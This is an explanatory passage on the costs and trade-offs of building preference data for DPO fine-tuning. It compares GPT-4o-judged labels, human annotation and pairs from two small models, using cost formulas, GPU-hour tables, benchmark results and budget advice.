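Whether a small gain is worth the money depends on the price of a pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having GPT-4o judge the answers for Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts costs about $10,000, or just under four cents per prompt. At that price, the team in the example would pay about $3,000 to have another 80,000 pairs judged, not counting the cost of finding prompts and writing answers.

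*SP^2DPO* (2026) gives a formula for such costs. With one judge and no repeated calls, it reduces to

cost = N · (T₁p₁ + T₂p₂) / 10⁶

where N is the number of pairs, T₁ and T₂ are the average numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes per pair, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices per million tokens. The team pays this once, and every later training run can reuse the labels.

Human labels cost much more. Liu and colleagues estimate that each pair their annotators labelled cost $0.10 to $0.70. At that rate, a set the size of Tülu 3's would cost between $27,000 and $190,000. Their work also took about nine months.

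Training is cheaper than either. For the 8B model, Mahadik and colleagues used 1,578 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for 15 runs on Dolci, or about 105 per run. Geng and colleagues report four to six hours per 100,000 pairs on one machine for a model of the same size, which agrees well if the machine has eight GPUs. The table assumes a price of $3 per GPU-hour:

| Item | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
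|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels for 271,000 prompts | | $10,000 |
| Answers from two small models for 265,000 prompts | 5 | $15 |
| Answers from the larger models in the Tülu 3 recipe | 80 | $240 |
| One 8B DPO run on 258,622 pairs | 105 | $320 |
| Search over 15 settings, including evaluation | 2,078 | $6,200 |

The two figures for generating answers are rough estimates that assume two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and hardware running at a tenth of its peak speed. The second also relies on Geng and colleagues' estimate that small models need about 6% of the original computation, and it leaves out fees for commercial models. Judging the answers was by far the largest expense in making the pairs, even if both figures are several times too low.

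Measuring the curve in the example would cost about $2,200 for an 8B model, including evaluation, if the team used partial runs for the two largest sizes. The new labels would cost $3,000, which is not much more. A team deciding on a small purchase could reasonably skip the full curve and compare only its largest set with half of that set, tuning both.

### Replacing the judge with two small models

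Geng and colleagues tested whether the $10,000 was necessary. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8B SFT model but made new delta-learning pairs from two small models, the larger of which was no better overall than the model they were training. After removing repeated prompts, they had 264,806 pairs. The table gives the average of 11 benchmarks, two of the individual scores and a separate average of six safety tests:

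| Preference data | Average | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 93.2 |
| Tülu 3, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 92.6 |

The best pair of small models matched the judged data on average. Its 0.4-point lead means little because the team tried several dataset sizes and five seeds to get that result and reported the best. Training on a subset usually worked slightly better than training on all 264,806 pairs. Safety fell with every set. The set with the best general result had the largest drop, mostly because the model became easier to trick.

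A second test isolates the value of the labels by having GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the two Qwen models. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the free labels.

However, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that the method did much worse in other settings. On the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, judged pairs from many models raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 points. Pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 points on average across several choices of the two models.

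The proposed explanation is that the policy learns to recognize the larger model's style. If a fraction a of the larger model's answers have some feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction b of the smaller model's do, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

½ + ½ |a − b|

If a is 80% and b is 30%, this is 75%. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs from the same two models can't remove the shortcut. Using nine models without a judge helped three of the four models tested. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, which is still well below the gain from judged data.

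The two papers differ in the models trained and the generators used, and neither fully explains the conflict. Answer length may be one factor. In the best set from Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. Since small-model pairs cost almost nothing to make, it makes sense to test 10,000 or 20,000 of them against judged pairs for the same prompts before paying for the rest of the judged pairs.

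### Where to spend the next dollar

A team that has copied its settings from another model or dataset should usually spend money on tuning before buying more labels. Mahadik and colleagues used 255 GPU-hours, or about $770 at the assumed price, to train and evaluate all nine settings for the 8B model on the 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The same money would buy about 21,000 labels from GPT-4o, but under the square-root-log law, going from 60,000 to 81,000 pairs would raise the gain from DPO by only about 1%.

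If the tuned curve is still clearly rising at the largest size, it makes sense to collect pairs for new prompts, because further pairs for the old prompts have generally added less. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, derives a bound that also favours more prompts over more answers per prompt when every sampled answer costs the same. Sampling several answers per prompt becomes more attractive when each prompt has its own cost, for example because people have to write it.

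If adding pairs no longer improves results, better pairs are more likely to help than more of the same. Geng and colleagues made 21 preference sets from Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Only two sets made the model worse, and both paired answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model. A team can estimate the gap in its data by rating a few thousand answers. If the gap is well below 0.55, using weaker rejected answers may help more than adding another 100,000 pairs.

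Some of the budget may be better spent on SFT examples than on preference pairs, especially if the starting model is weak. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, extra SFT examples raised mathematics scores, but extra pairs did not. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) estimates that a synthetic SFT example costs roughly one to two times as much as a preference label. It also found that the exact split between SFT and DPO matters less as SFT examples become more expensive.

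Human labels are hard to justify for general helpfulness. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). Synthetic data reached high win rates for as little as $200 to $400, which would be enough to label 5,000 to 11,000 prompts at Tülu 3's price. Human data needed a budget about a hundred times larger to catch up on helpfulness, and it never caught up on summarization. One widely used source of human data did much worse than another, even after the team removed duplicates and restricted the topics.

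Human judgment is still necessary when no model can be trusted to know what the users want, but a classifier may reduce the number of human labels needed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 500 labelled pairs, and used it to label the rest of the dataset. On a set of human dialogues, DPO with these labels did about as well as DPO on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 pairs with original labels. At 70 cents each, 500 labels cost $350, so a team can try this before committing to a large annotation project.
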